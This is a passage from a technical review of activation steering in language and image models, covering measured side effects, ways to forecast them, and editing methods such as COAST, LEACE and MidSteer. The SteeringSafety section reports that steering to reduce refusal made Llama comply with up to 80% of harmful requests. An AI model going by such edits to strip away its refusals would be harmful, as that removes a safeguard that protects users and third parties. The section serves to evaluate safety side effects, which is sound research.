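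The proof allows all but one of the concepts to change in every pair, as long as each concept stays fixed in some pairs and, for any two concepts, some pairs change one but not the other. The directions of the changing concepts must also be linearly independent, the sizes of their shifts must vary continuously, and the autoencoder must have the right number of coordinates and the right average number of shifts. Under these conditions, the autoencoder recovers every concept's direction up to order and scale, and each direction is a steering vector for a single concept.

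Joshi and colleagues tested the method mainly on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the average correlation between the learned coordinates and the concept labels, where 1 is perfect. GemmaScope is a published set of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and the linear probe learns from the labels directly:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
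| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The advantage over GemmaScope was large for the correlated words but small for TruthfulQA and refusal. The probe matched the labels better on all four real data sets, though linear probes steered poorly in AxBench.

To test steering, Joshi and colleagues compared each vector with the actual difference between two texts that differed in one concept. Their vectors matched these differences more closely than the other methods' vectors did, especially when concepts were correlated or changed together. A vector for turning English into French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Users of the method would still have to choose the number of coordinates. Using more coordinates than changing concepts made the learned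 concepts match the true ones much less closely but improved steering.

The guarantee covers only concepts that change in the training pairs. Gao and colleagues prove that, under superposition, different combinations of concepts can produce the same difference between activations. Suppose three concepts have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the same plane. If only the third changes in the training pairs, the method can recover (1, 1) correctly. But adding (1, 1) is the same as raising the other two concepts together, so even a uniquely determined vector can have side effects.

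Joshi and colleagues ran only one test on generated text, in which they used a gender vector and counted pronouns. Their vector produced mostly female pronouns at a lower strength than GemmaScope's did, but they did not score any unrelated behaviour.

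## How large are steering side effects, and can they be forecast?

Researchers can't infer a steering vector's side effects from its effect on the target behaviour, so they have to measure each behaviour separately. Ong and colleagues measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others, then tested whether they could forecast the results from the unsteered model. A typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, most of them slightly. The forecasts predicted the direction of change fairly well but were poor at identifying which behaviours would change most.

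### The 67-behaviour experiment

The behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include asking clarifying questions, using analogies, writing unit tests, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues wrote roughly 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They used these pairs to build difference-of-means vectors in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

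The experiment used six sets of 16 prompts because it would have missed many side effects with only one kind. For example, a model has no reason to write unit tests while comforting an angry customer. The sets covered ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing, and requests that are harmful or only sound harmful. The prompts give the model chances to show different behaviours without naming those behaviours.

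To keep the text from degenerating, the researchers limited each vector to strengths that raised perplexity under the unsteered model by at most 20%, and they rejected repetitive text. The range of strengths is symmetric around zero, so it includes steering against the behaviour. They generated four answers to each prompt at each of five strengths, or about 128,000 answers per model.

Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. Each score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Small shifts are therefore visible, since a judge split evenly between 2 and 3 gives 2.5. Qwen-3.6-27B, from a different model family, rescored some of the answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Gemma's.

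Each matrix entry M_ij is the slope of score against strength, averaged over the prompts. The researchers convert it into points on the judge's scale:

Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

Here w_i is the width of the range of strengths for vector i. If the slope is 5 and the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02, the side effect is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points.

### Many small effects

Not every vector worked. The researchers kept those that significantly changed their own behaviour in the intended direction, but measured their effects on all 67 behaviours:

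| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Share of possible side effects that were significant | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Significant side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of these, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of these above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

The median effect across the whole range from steering down to steering up is about 7% to 8% of the distance from 1 to 4. The typical change from the unsteered model is therefore only about half as large, or a little over a tenth of a point.

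Some effects are much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours in that model, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine. The vectors with the most side effects were not the same in all three models, so a matrix measured on one model is a poor guide to another model's side effects.

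Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This suggests that the side effects are not noise in the judge's scores, although the check covered only six cases and one random seed. Fernando and Guitchounts found that a model's output is sensitive to few directions, which a random vector in thousands of dimensions mostly misses. The small change therefore doesn't mean that only meaningful vectors are disruptive.

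### One pattern behind most of the effects

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. It can be written as

M_ij ≈ a_i b_j

where a_i measures how far vector i moves the text from terse to elaborate, and b_j measures how much behaviour j rises when the text becomes more elaborate. Steering towards minimal answers, for example, lowered both initiative and the use of examples by about 0.9 points in Gemma-3-4B. Bhandari and colleagues suspected a similar shared axis behind their personality traits.

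The pattern remained when the researchers corrected the scores for response length, which accounts for at most 19% of the variation in the side effects. So although the judge might give longer answers higher scores on many behaviours, that would not fully explain the pattern. Overlap between the definitions of the behaviours would not fully explain it either, because in unsteered text the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explains only 9% to 10% of the variance.

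Controlling how elaborate the answers are would not remove all side effects. About half of the significant ones lie mostly outside the pattern, and more than 80% keep their sign after the pattern is removed. In the two Gemma models, most of the side effects on the main safety behaviours also lie outside the pattern. Someone who checks only whether a vector makes answers longer or shorter could easily miss a change in refusals.

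### Why cosine similarity fails

InterFaceGAN's face edits affected each other unequally. In the language models, the two effects even had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When Ong and colleagues retested both effects in each such pair, the signs were still opposite in all 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 they could retest in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

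The elaboration pattern alone could produce such pairs. Suppose that thoroughness has a = 1 and b = 1, while disclosing uncertainty has a = −0.5 and b = 0.5. The effect of thoroughness on disclosing uncertainty is then 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the reverse effect is −0.5 × 1 = −0.5.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so when two behaviours have opposite effects on each other, it must get one of the two signs wrong. To test how well it predicts side effects overall, the researchers left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line relating cosine similarity to side effects among the rest, and used the line to predict the omitted effects. Cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of several variants reached 23%, but the best variant differed between models, and identifying it required measuring the side effects first. In a smaller experiment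 that steered each behaviour at its own layer, cosine similarity explained none of the variance.

Asymmetry accounts for only part of this failure. These matrices can be split into a symmetric part, the average of the two effects in each pair, and an antisymmetric part, half their difference. The antisymmetric part made up 35% to 41% of their total squared size. A perfect symmetric measure would have missed that part but could still have explained much more than 23%. The more basic problem is that cosine compares v_i with v_j, while the side effect depends on v_i and the readout direction r_j.

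Across the vectors in this experiment, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction was almost uncorrelated with its measured effect on refusals (correlations between −0.10 and −0.02). Some researchers find a low cosine reassuring when they check a new vector for safety, but here it was not useful evidence that the vector would leave refusals unchanged.

### A case for overlap

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, argue that the overlap between vectors does predict side effects. They steered answers to questions about climate change towards one of four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or the ethics of the future. They put the dot products of all the vectors in a table, called the Gram matrix, and multiply the requested strengths by its inverse. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8,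 a request to raise only the first value becomes

2.78d₁ − 2.22d₂

This sum has a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂. It is InterFaceGAN's projection, scaled up to restore the full effect on the target.

Judges compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the answer that put more emphasis on a given value. A score of 50% therefore means no change. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

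| Vectors | Steered value | Average of the other three | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast vectors, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Contrast vectors, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
| Probe directions, uncorrected | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 |

Pan and colleagues present the rise from 5.9 to 14.0 as evidence for their account, but the middle column is evidence against it. The contrast vectors overlapped heavily, so uncorrected steering should have raised the other three values, yet their average stayed almost exactly at 50%. The probe directions were nearly orthogonal and gave the same result. The correction increased the difference mainly by lowering the other values to 7 points below their normal emphasis, which is itself a side effect. It may suit someone who wants one value to stand out, provided they don't need the others to stay unchanged.

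### Forecasting from the unsteered model

Ong and colleagues compare a steering vector with a readout instead of with another steering vector. They learned the matrix W and the probes r_j from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, which the judge had scored. W carries the vector from the steered layer to a later one, where the probe reads it, so the forecast side effect is

(Wv_i) · r_j

In an invented model with two coordinates, the vector for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the vector for disclosing uncertainty is (0.6, 0.8). Between the two layers, W turns (x, y) into (x − y, 0.5x + y). At the later layer, the probe for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the probe for uncertainty is (0, 1).

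| Vector added | What it becomes at the later layer | Forecast change in thoroughness | Forecast change in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (−0.2, 1.1) | −0.2 | 1.1 |

The two side effects have opposite signs, as they did in Gemma-3-4B. The cosine between the vectors is 0.6, so a forecast based on it would wrongly predict that steering towards either behaviour increases the other. Applying the probes directly to the vectors, without W, also fails here because it predicts side effects of 0 and 0.6.

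### How good the forecasts were

To test the method on a vector with no measured side effects, the researchers ranked the behaviours from the largest forecast fall to the largest forecast rise and compared this with the measured ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Forecast for a new vector | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
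|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe alone, v_i · r_j | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| W and probe, (Wv_i) · r_j | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the real change at the later layer | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Side effects copied from the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

In a second test, the researchers held out an affected behaviour instead of a vector, and the full method achieved correlations of 0.27 to 0.37. It beat plain cosine in all six comparisons, five of them significantly. These tests covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably. With all 67 included, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.30. Comparing the behaviours' written definitions gave only 0.07 to 0.10, so common sense about which behaviours belong together is a poor guide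 to side effects.

Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Steering the model and giving the probes the real change at the later layer clearly improved the forecasts only in Gemma-3-12B. But fitting new readout directions to the measured effects of other vectors raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70. Linear readout directions can therefore predict much of what steering does, but training probes on ordinary text does not produce the right ones.

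Copying side effects from the most similar vector also worked better than forecasting them, even though similarity was measured by cosine. Two vectors that point the same way have the same dot product with every readout direction, so they should have similar side effects. Cosine is therefore useful for comparing two edits, although it is a weak predictor of how one edit changes the other's target behaviour. Copying requires that someone has already measured a matrix for the same model.

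### Direction and size

In the tenth of forecasts with the largest predicted effects, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity got the sign right in 66% to 75% of its own strongest forecasts, and the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance. The probes' practical advantage is that they can forecast changes in behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector.

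The forecasts also missed most of the largest side effects. The top tenth of forecasts included only 18% to 23% of the top tenth of measured effects, though the forecast sign was right for at least 90% of those.

A simpler rule, picking the behaviours that are most sensitive on average to other vectors, finds large side effects better than the forecasting method. Of five behaviours picked per vector this way, 42% to 54% were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecasting method. Some behaviours change easily whichever behaviour is steered. The affected behaviour alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, while the steered behaviour alone explains 5% to 15%. The averages have to come from earlier steering experiments, but once someone has measured them for a model, they can use them to choose which behaviours to check for every new vector.

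The forecasting method can also rank whole vectors by how disruptive they are. The length of Wv_i had a rank correlation of 0.51 to 0.79 with a vector's average side effect. Disruptive vectors had lower strength limits, which complicates the comparison. After controlling for this, the correlation was about 0.6 in the two larger models, but only 0.27 and no longer statistically significant in Gemma-3-4B.

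### What the matrix can miss

All these results depend on a language model's judgement. One researcher rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, but started from ratings drafted by a language model. The rank correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. Only four behaviours reached the threshold of 0.70 that the team had set in advance: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and the use of analogies. The two model judges agree strongly, so the scores are consistent, but both judges could be making the same mistakes.

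The design can detect an effect of about 0.10 to 0.12 points if the effect rises or falls steadily with steering strength. It would miss a behaviour that increases when steering in either direction. For instance, scores of 2.4, 2.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4 at the five strengths give a slope of zero. The researchers tested for curvature only among effects that were already significant, and found little. Averaging over 96 prompts can also hide a side effect that raises a behaviour in coding and lowers it in emotional support.

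The matrix doesn't show how large the side effects are for a given amount of intended change. In image editing, Attribute Dependency adjusts each edit until it changes the target by the same amount. Ong and colleagues instead push each vector as far as the text quality allows, so a vector may have small side effects because it is precise or because it is weak. The 67 behaviours also don't include plain factual accuracy, so a vector could make answers wrong without the matrix showing it.

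### Side effects on safety tests

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used 18 existing datasets, many of which have correct answers. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards five goals: refusing fewer harmful requests, contradicting a supplied text less often, inventing fewer facts, showing less explicit bias, and showing less implicit bias. They then tested each steered model on the behaviours that the steering did not target, including reasoning, honesty, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

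The researchers compared five methods. DIM and ACE both start from a difference of means. DIM removes the part of each activation that lies along this vector, and ACE resets that part to its average in the negative examples. The other three methods add a vector. CAA uses a difference of means from multiple-choice questions, PCA uses the main axis along which the example activations vary, and LAT uses the main axis of the differences between randomly paired examples. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that worked best on separate validation questions. They rejected settings that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions, so the results come from fairly restrained steering.

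Their measure of entanglement is

√[ (1/n) Σ_d (y′_d − y_d)² ]

where y_d and y′_d are the scores on dataset d before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the target area. Squaring gives large changes more weight. Four changes of 5 points give an entanglement of 5, but one change of 20 points and three of zero give 10.

The table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over models and methods and leaving out political views. The figure in brackets is the share of the squared change that was harmful:

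| Area tested | Refusal reduced | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Honesty and factuality | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | 	target | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | target |
| Refusal | target | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
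| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Steering to reduce refusal did the most damage, especially to social behaviours. Individual social scores worsened by up to 76%, and commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. Reasoning hardly changed under any kind of steering. Across all combinations, 515 changes were harmful and 343 were beneficial. The harmful changes were also larger, and made up 84% of the sum of squared changes.

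The averages probably understate the side effects of successful steering, because they include methods that barely worked, and such methods usually have few side effects. On the validation questions, DIM made Llama comply with 80% of harmful requests and ACE with 65%, while the other three methods reached at most 7%. When steering refusal, Siu and colleagues only reduced it, so their results don't show the side effects of increasing it.

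Two vectors built for the same purpose can have different side effects. In Llama, both PCA and CAA reduced invented facts, but PCA also reduced contradictions of supplied texts, while CAA increased them. Side effects also depend on the model. Steering against contradictions moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across all hallucination steering, the shifts ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right. Because the entanglement formula squares each change, it would give equal shifts in opposite directions the same score.

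Unlike the 67-behaviour matrix, these tests can detect a loss of reasoning or factual accuracy. But they compare each steered model with the unsteered one at a single strength, so they cannot show how side effects grow as steering gets stronger. They also give only limited evidence that side effects between two behaviours are asymmetric. Reducing refusal changed bias by 2.8 points and reducing bias changed refusal by 0.7, but the refusal edits were much stronger.

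The largest side effects also have the least certain scores. For social behaviours, GPT-4o judged about 110 answers per dataset, and earlier work measured its agreement with people at 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judges for refusal and invented facts reached 0.92 and 0.86. Answers to open questions stopped after 64 tokens, so the tests would miss a side effect that appears only later.

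## Which methods reduce side effects, and at what cost?

Forecasts can show which behaviours to check, but they don't remove any side effects. Every method that reduces them holds something fixed: a person's identity, a list of named attributes, as much of the activation as possible, or the model's response to inputs that need no steering. Most protect only what someone specified in advance, and they usually weaken the target effect, make the text less fluent or take more computing time.

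### Edits that depend on the starting face

InterFaceGAN adds the same direction to every face. Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *StyleFlow*, instead calculate a separate edit for each one. They generated 10,000 faces with StyleGAN and used existing classifiers to assign each face 17 numbers for attributes such as age, glasses, pose and lighting. They then trained a reversible network Φ on the pairs of codes and attributes. To edit a face with code w and attributes a, they calculate

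z₀ = Φ⁻¹(w, a)

w′ = Φ(z₀, a′)

where a′ is the new list of attributes. Training makes z₀ follow the same bell curve whatever the attributes are, so ideally it holds everything about the face that a leaves out. This is like keeping a child's height percentile and looking up the height for a new age. The data don't fully determine z₀, however. Another network could fit the same faces and attributes equally well but match each young face with a different old one.

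Abdal and colleagues edited lighting, pose and expression one after another. A face-recognition network classified 95% of the results as the same person as in the original, compared with 55% for GANSpace and 30% for InterFaceGAN. They matched the strength of the GANSpace and InterFaceGAN edits by hand. Every percentage in this comparison is a multiple of five, so the test may have covered only about 20 faces.

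The method needs attribute labels, and each edit took 0.61 seconds. The network also has to train on the attributes together. When it trained on one attribute at a time, a gender edit also changed age.

Directions for the same type of edit differed by up to 36 degrees between faces. The paths were also curved, but straight approximations still gave better results than the rival methods. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adapting the direction to the face. An ordinary steering vector can't do this, because it is the same for every prompt.

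*Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) divides an edit into small steps and recalculates the direction at each one. The method trains a small classifier on latent codes, using only 30 examples per attribute value, and follows its gradient, which estimates the target's readout direction at the current code. Before each step, it removes from this direction the coordinates that the other attributes are most sensitive to, usually 50 to 250 for each attribute. This reduces the overlap with the other readout directions but doesn't make it exactly zero.

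In a test with 3,000 faces, 69% of gender edits changed gender without changing smile, glasses or age, compared with 59% for InterFaceGAN. For age edits, the figures were 61% and 56%. The test covered only these four attributes, and the best number of coordinates to remove varied by attribute.

*Adaptive Nonlinear Latent Transformation for Conditional Face Editing* (2023) describes another method that edits in adaptive steps and penalizes codes outside StyleGAN's usual range. Without the adaptive steps and the penalty, the edits preserved identity and other attributes much less well.

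### Penalties for changing identity

Researchers can also write the thing they want to preserve into the training objective. Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, let users describe an edit in words. They use CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, and look for a new code w′ that minimises

text mismatch + λ₁‖w′ − w‖ + λ₂(1 − cos(R(w), R(w′)))

R(w) stands for the image's face-recognition features. The middle term keeps the new code close to the old one, and the last term keeps the person recognisable. For edits meant to change identity, such as making someone look like a celebrity, Patashnik and colleagues lower λ₂ or set it to zero.

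Searching for the best code took 98 seconds per image. Training a network to predict the edit took 10 to 12 hours per description but reduced the time per image to 75 milliseconds. For eight descriptions, the predicted edits for different faces had average cosines between 0.73 and 0.84, or angles of about 33 to 43 degrees, similar to the spread in StyleFlow.

*Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) measures the effect of an identity penalty on edits that change how dominant a face looks. With the penalty, the similarity between the original and edited faces rose from 0.894 to as much as 0.932. Yet people agreed that the edit had preserved the identity in only 60% of the pairs, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that people will see the same person.

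A heavier identity penalty also weakens the edit, according to *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (2021), and it doesn't preserve every other attribute. *Predict, Prevent, and Evaluate* (2021) criticises StyleCLIP's objective because it cannot distinguish entangled edits from disentangled ones. For example, a face that gains wrinkles along with grey hair can match the description "grey hair" and still be recognisable. *A Latent Transformer for Disentangled Face Editing in Images and Videos* (2021) adds a separate penalty for changing other labelled attributes. Without it, editing the target attribute changed those attributes too.

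Patashnik and colleagues also developed a method that edits images along a fixed direction in StyleGAN's space S, leaving out channels whose relevance to the description falls below a threshold. At a high threshold, a grey-hair edit changed only the hair colour, while at a lower one it also changed wrinkles and the shape of the face. Raising the threshold reduced side effects but made the intended change less visible. For a broad attribute such as age, a high threshold can remove part of the intended change.

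### Concept Sliders

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, developed a similar kind of protection for diffusion models. A slider changes the network's weights instead of its internal values:

W = W₀ + αBA

The fine-tuning method LoRA adds αBA to an original weight matrix W₀. B and A are two thin matrices whose product can change the weights in only a few independent ways, and α works like a steering strength.

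A diffusion model predicts the noise in an image, given a prompt. Gandikota and colleagues train the slider to shift this prediction by

η Σ_p [ε(c₊, p) − ε(c₋, p)]

where ε is the original model's prediction, c₊ and c₋ are opposite descriptions, such as "old" and "young", and η sets the size of the shift. Each p is an attribute to protect. For an age slider, p might be a race, so the two prompts describe an old and a young person of the same race. Naming the race on both sides stops the model from filling in a different one for each age. The method therefore applies White's idea of balancing examples to prompts.

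In a test with 2,500 images from Stable Diffusion XL, an age slider trained with protected attributes and restricted to thin matrices changed apparent race or gender in 10% of the images. This rose to 36% without the protected attributes and 19% without the restriction. The protection didn't weaken the edit, since the images' match to the intended age improved by 3.93 with it and 3.39 without it.

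The main drawback is that someone has to name the attributes to protect and train a slider for each concept. The interference test counted changes in race and gender, so it can't show how well the method protects unnamed attributes. However, a general measure of visual change fell from 0.17 to 0.06. To preserve the layout, Gandikota and colleagues also switch the slider on only after the first denoising steps, which can weaken the edit.

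Researchers still build on this idea. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes training-free sliders for images, audio and video, and *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) uses a small trained adapter to switch the lights in a picture on and off.

### The least-disturbance edit

A language model has too many behaviours for anyone to name them all. An alternative is to choose the edit with the smallest average effect on everything else. Let δ be the edit and d the target's readout direction. We want the change in the target, the dot product dᵀδ, to equal a. The side effect on another feature with readout direction f is fᵀδ, and the average squared side effect over all such features is

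E[(fᵀδ)²] = δᵀΣδ, where Σ = E[ffᵀ]

To minimise this cost while keeping dᵀδ = a, we set the gradient of the cost, 2Σδ, equal to a multiple of d. The edit must then be a multiple of Σ⁻¹d, and the required change in the target fixes its size:

δ = aΣ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

The cost of this edit is a²/(dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

Suppose that there are two coordinates with unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, and that d = (1, 0). The matrices are

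Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

with semicolons separating the rows. The simplest edit, a(1, 0), costs a². The best edit is a(1, −0.8), which costs (1 − 1.28 + 0.64)a² = 0.36a². Both raise the target by a, but the best edit causes 64% less squared side effect. It achieves this even though it is 28% longer, because it moves mostly in directions to which few other features are sensitive.

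If one other feature's readout direction dominates Σ, the formula approaches ordinary projection. The general formula protects all features at once, but only on average, so one important behaviour could still change a lot.

Nobody can list the readout directions of all features, so researchers must estimate Σ. One substitute is the second moment of ordinary activations, E[hhᵀ], which is the covariance matrix if their mean is zero. If activations are sums of feature directions, this matrix gives more weight to features that occur often or strongly. But using it in place of Σ assumes that the model reads each feature along the same direction in which it writes that feature, which did not hold in several of the experiments on steering vectors.

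Minimising this cost can also push activations out of their normal range, which increases the risk of incoherent text. If the matrix in the example describes a bell-shaped cloud of activations, the simple edit with a = 1 moves a point 1.7 standard deviations from the centre. The best edit moves it 2.8, because it lowers the second coordinate while raising the first, although the two usually rise together. An edit of (1, 0.8) would follow the correlation and move the point only one standard deviation, but its cost would be 2.92.

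### COAST

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* describes COAST, a 2026 method that minimises the same kind of cost with two more conditions. The activation must keep its length, and it must reach a chosen cosine with the target direction. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the problem is to find the x that minimises

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = α

where h is the original activation and d is now the steering direction. If we picture the possible activations as a globe with d at the north pole, the second condition fixes the latitude. White's arc goes due north from h to that latitude. COAST starts where the arc ends and moves along the latitude in small steps to a place with a lower cost. If all directions are equally costly, the arc's endpoint is already the best solution.

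The researchers steered four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters towards a safety-related target, and tested knowledge and reasoning on six small general benchmarks. At the same rate of success on the target, COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of ordinary vector addition. But most of this advantage came from following the arc, not from the extra cost calculation. Averaged over steering strengths, the accuracies were:

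| Model | Arc only | COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88% | 72.17% |

COAST reached the target slightly more often in three of the models and slightly less often in Qwen. The arc's advantage over addition conflicts with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that addition did less damage than rotation. However, they compared the methods at the same angle, while this experiment compared them at the same success rate.

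In Qwen, the correlation between estimated cost and accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark. This is weaker evidence for the cost measure than it seems, because stronger steering raises the estimated cost and lowers accuracy regardless of which directions matter.

COAST requires a steering direction and a sample of ordinary activations to estimate Σ. It slows text generation by 0.9% to 4% compared with an unsteered model.

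### Erasing a concept with LEACE

LEACE, a method by Belrose and colleagues, removes every linear trace of a concept from a set of activations. Gaintseva and colleagues use it as the starting point for their theory of steering. LEACE changes each activation x to Ax + b, where the matrix A and the vector b minimise

E‖Ax + b − x‖², subject to Cov(Ax + b, Z) = 0

Z is the concept's label, for instance 1 for toxic text and 0 for other text. The condition means that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess at Z, as measured by squared error. For a single yes-or-no concept, and if Σ is now the covariance matrix of the activations and has an inverse, the solution simplifies to

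x′ = x − c [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

where μ is the average activation and c is the covariance between the activation and the label. The vector c points along the difference of means. LEACE estimates how much of the concept is present with one direction, Σ⁻¹c, and removes it along another, c. Ordinary erasure, x − (x · s)s, uses the same steering vector s for both.

If both correlated coordinates from the earlier example have a mean of zero and only the first varies with the concept, c points along (1, 0). Ordinary erasure sets the first coordinate to zero, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second coordinate, with an average squared change of 0.36. Both methods remove the linear correlation with the concept, but LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second, since that part is uncorrelated with the concept.

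Gaintseva and colleagues prove that ordinary erasure is a special case of LEACE if s has length 1 and the activations have a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix (all coordinates have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated). The result doesn't cover steering by addition, which shifts examples with and without the concept equally and so doesn't change the covariance between the activations and the concept.

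### Switching concepts with MidSteer

The usual way to replace one concept with another, such as horses with motorcycles, is a reflection, x − 2(x · s)s, which reverses the component of x along s. Gaintseva and colleagues show that this is the best possible two-way swap under the same conditions on the mean and covariance, and they derive a version for other covariances, called LEACE-Switch. Both methods also turn motorcycles into horses, because they swap the concepts in both directions.

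MidSteer makes the change in one direction only. It minimises the same disturbance as LEACE, subject to

Cov(Ax + b, Z₁) = Cov(x, Z₂)

where Z₁ labels the original concept and Z₂ its replacement. For two single concepts with covariance vectors c₁ and c₂, this gives

x′ = x + (c₂ − c₁) [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁)

The fraction estimates how much of the original concept is present, and the edit replaces that amount with the new concept. If Z₂ is constant, c₂ is zero and the formula becomes LEACE.

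The researchers tested horse-to-motorcycle switching in Stable Diffusion XL. In the table, higher scores mean that the images look more like motorcycles, and the last two rows show how much unrelated images changed:

| | No steering | Reflection | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle score, horse prompts | 49.1 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Motorcycle score, motorcycle prompts | 70.7 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 70.7 |
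| Change in cow images | 0 | 42.7 | 25.2 | 23.9 |
| Change in images of legislators | 0 | 24.6 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer left motorcycles as they were. MidSteer hardly differed from LEACE-Switch on unrelated images, and the reflection changed the legislators least.

They also tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, and violence to peace in Stable Diffusion XL. These are the results at the highest strength in their main comparison:

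| | No steering | Reflection | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: toxicity | 0.371 | 0.380 | 0.346 | 0.281 |
| Llama: helpfulness | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.116 | 0.117 |
| Llama: unrelated concepts, out of 10 | 8.46 | 3.11 | 8.47 | 8.48 |
| Images: violence | 99.6 | 20.8 | 28.2 | 6.0 |
| Images: peace | 71.8 | 96.5 | 54.5 | 94.0 |
| Images: unrelated concepts | 51.5 | 50.4 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
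| Images: change from unsteered | 0 | 122.2 | 121.6 | 134.6 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity by about a quarter without harming sarcasm, creativity, politeness or mathematics, the four unrelated concepts. In images, it removed the most violence but also changed the most else, and the reflection produced slightly higher peace scores. Strengths are not equivalent across methods, because a full switch takes a strength of 2 for the reflection and LEACE-Switch but only 1 for MidSteer.

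LEACE and MidSteer need labelled examples of each concept and a good estimate of the covariances. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 examples for the concepts and 50,000 for the overall covariance. After that, users can build the edit into the model's weights, so it doesn't slow generation.

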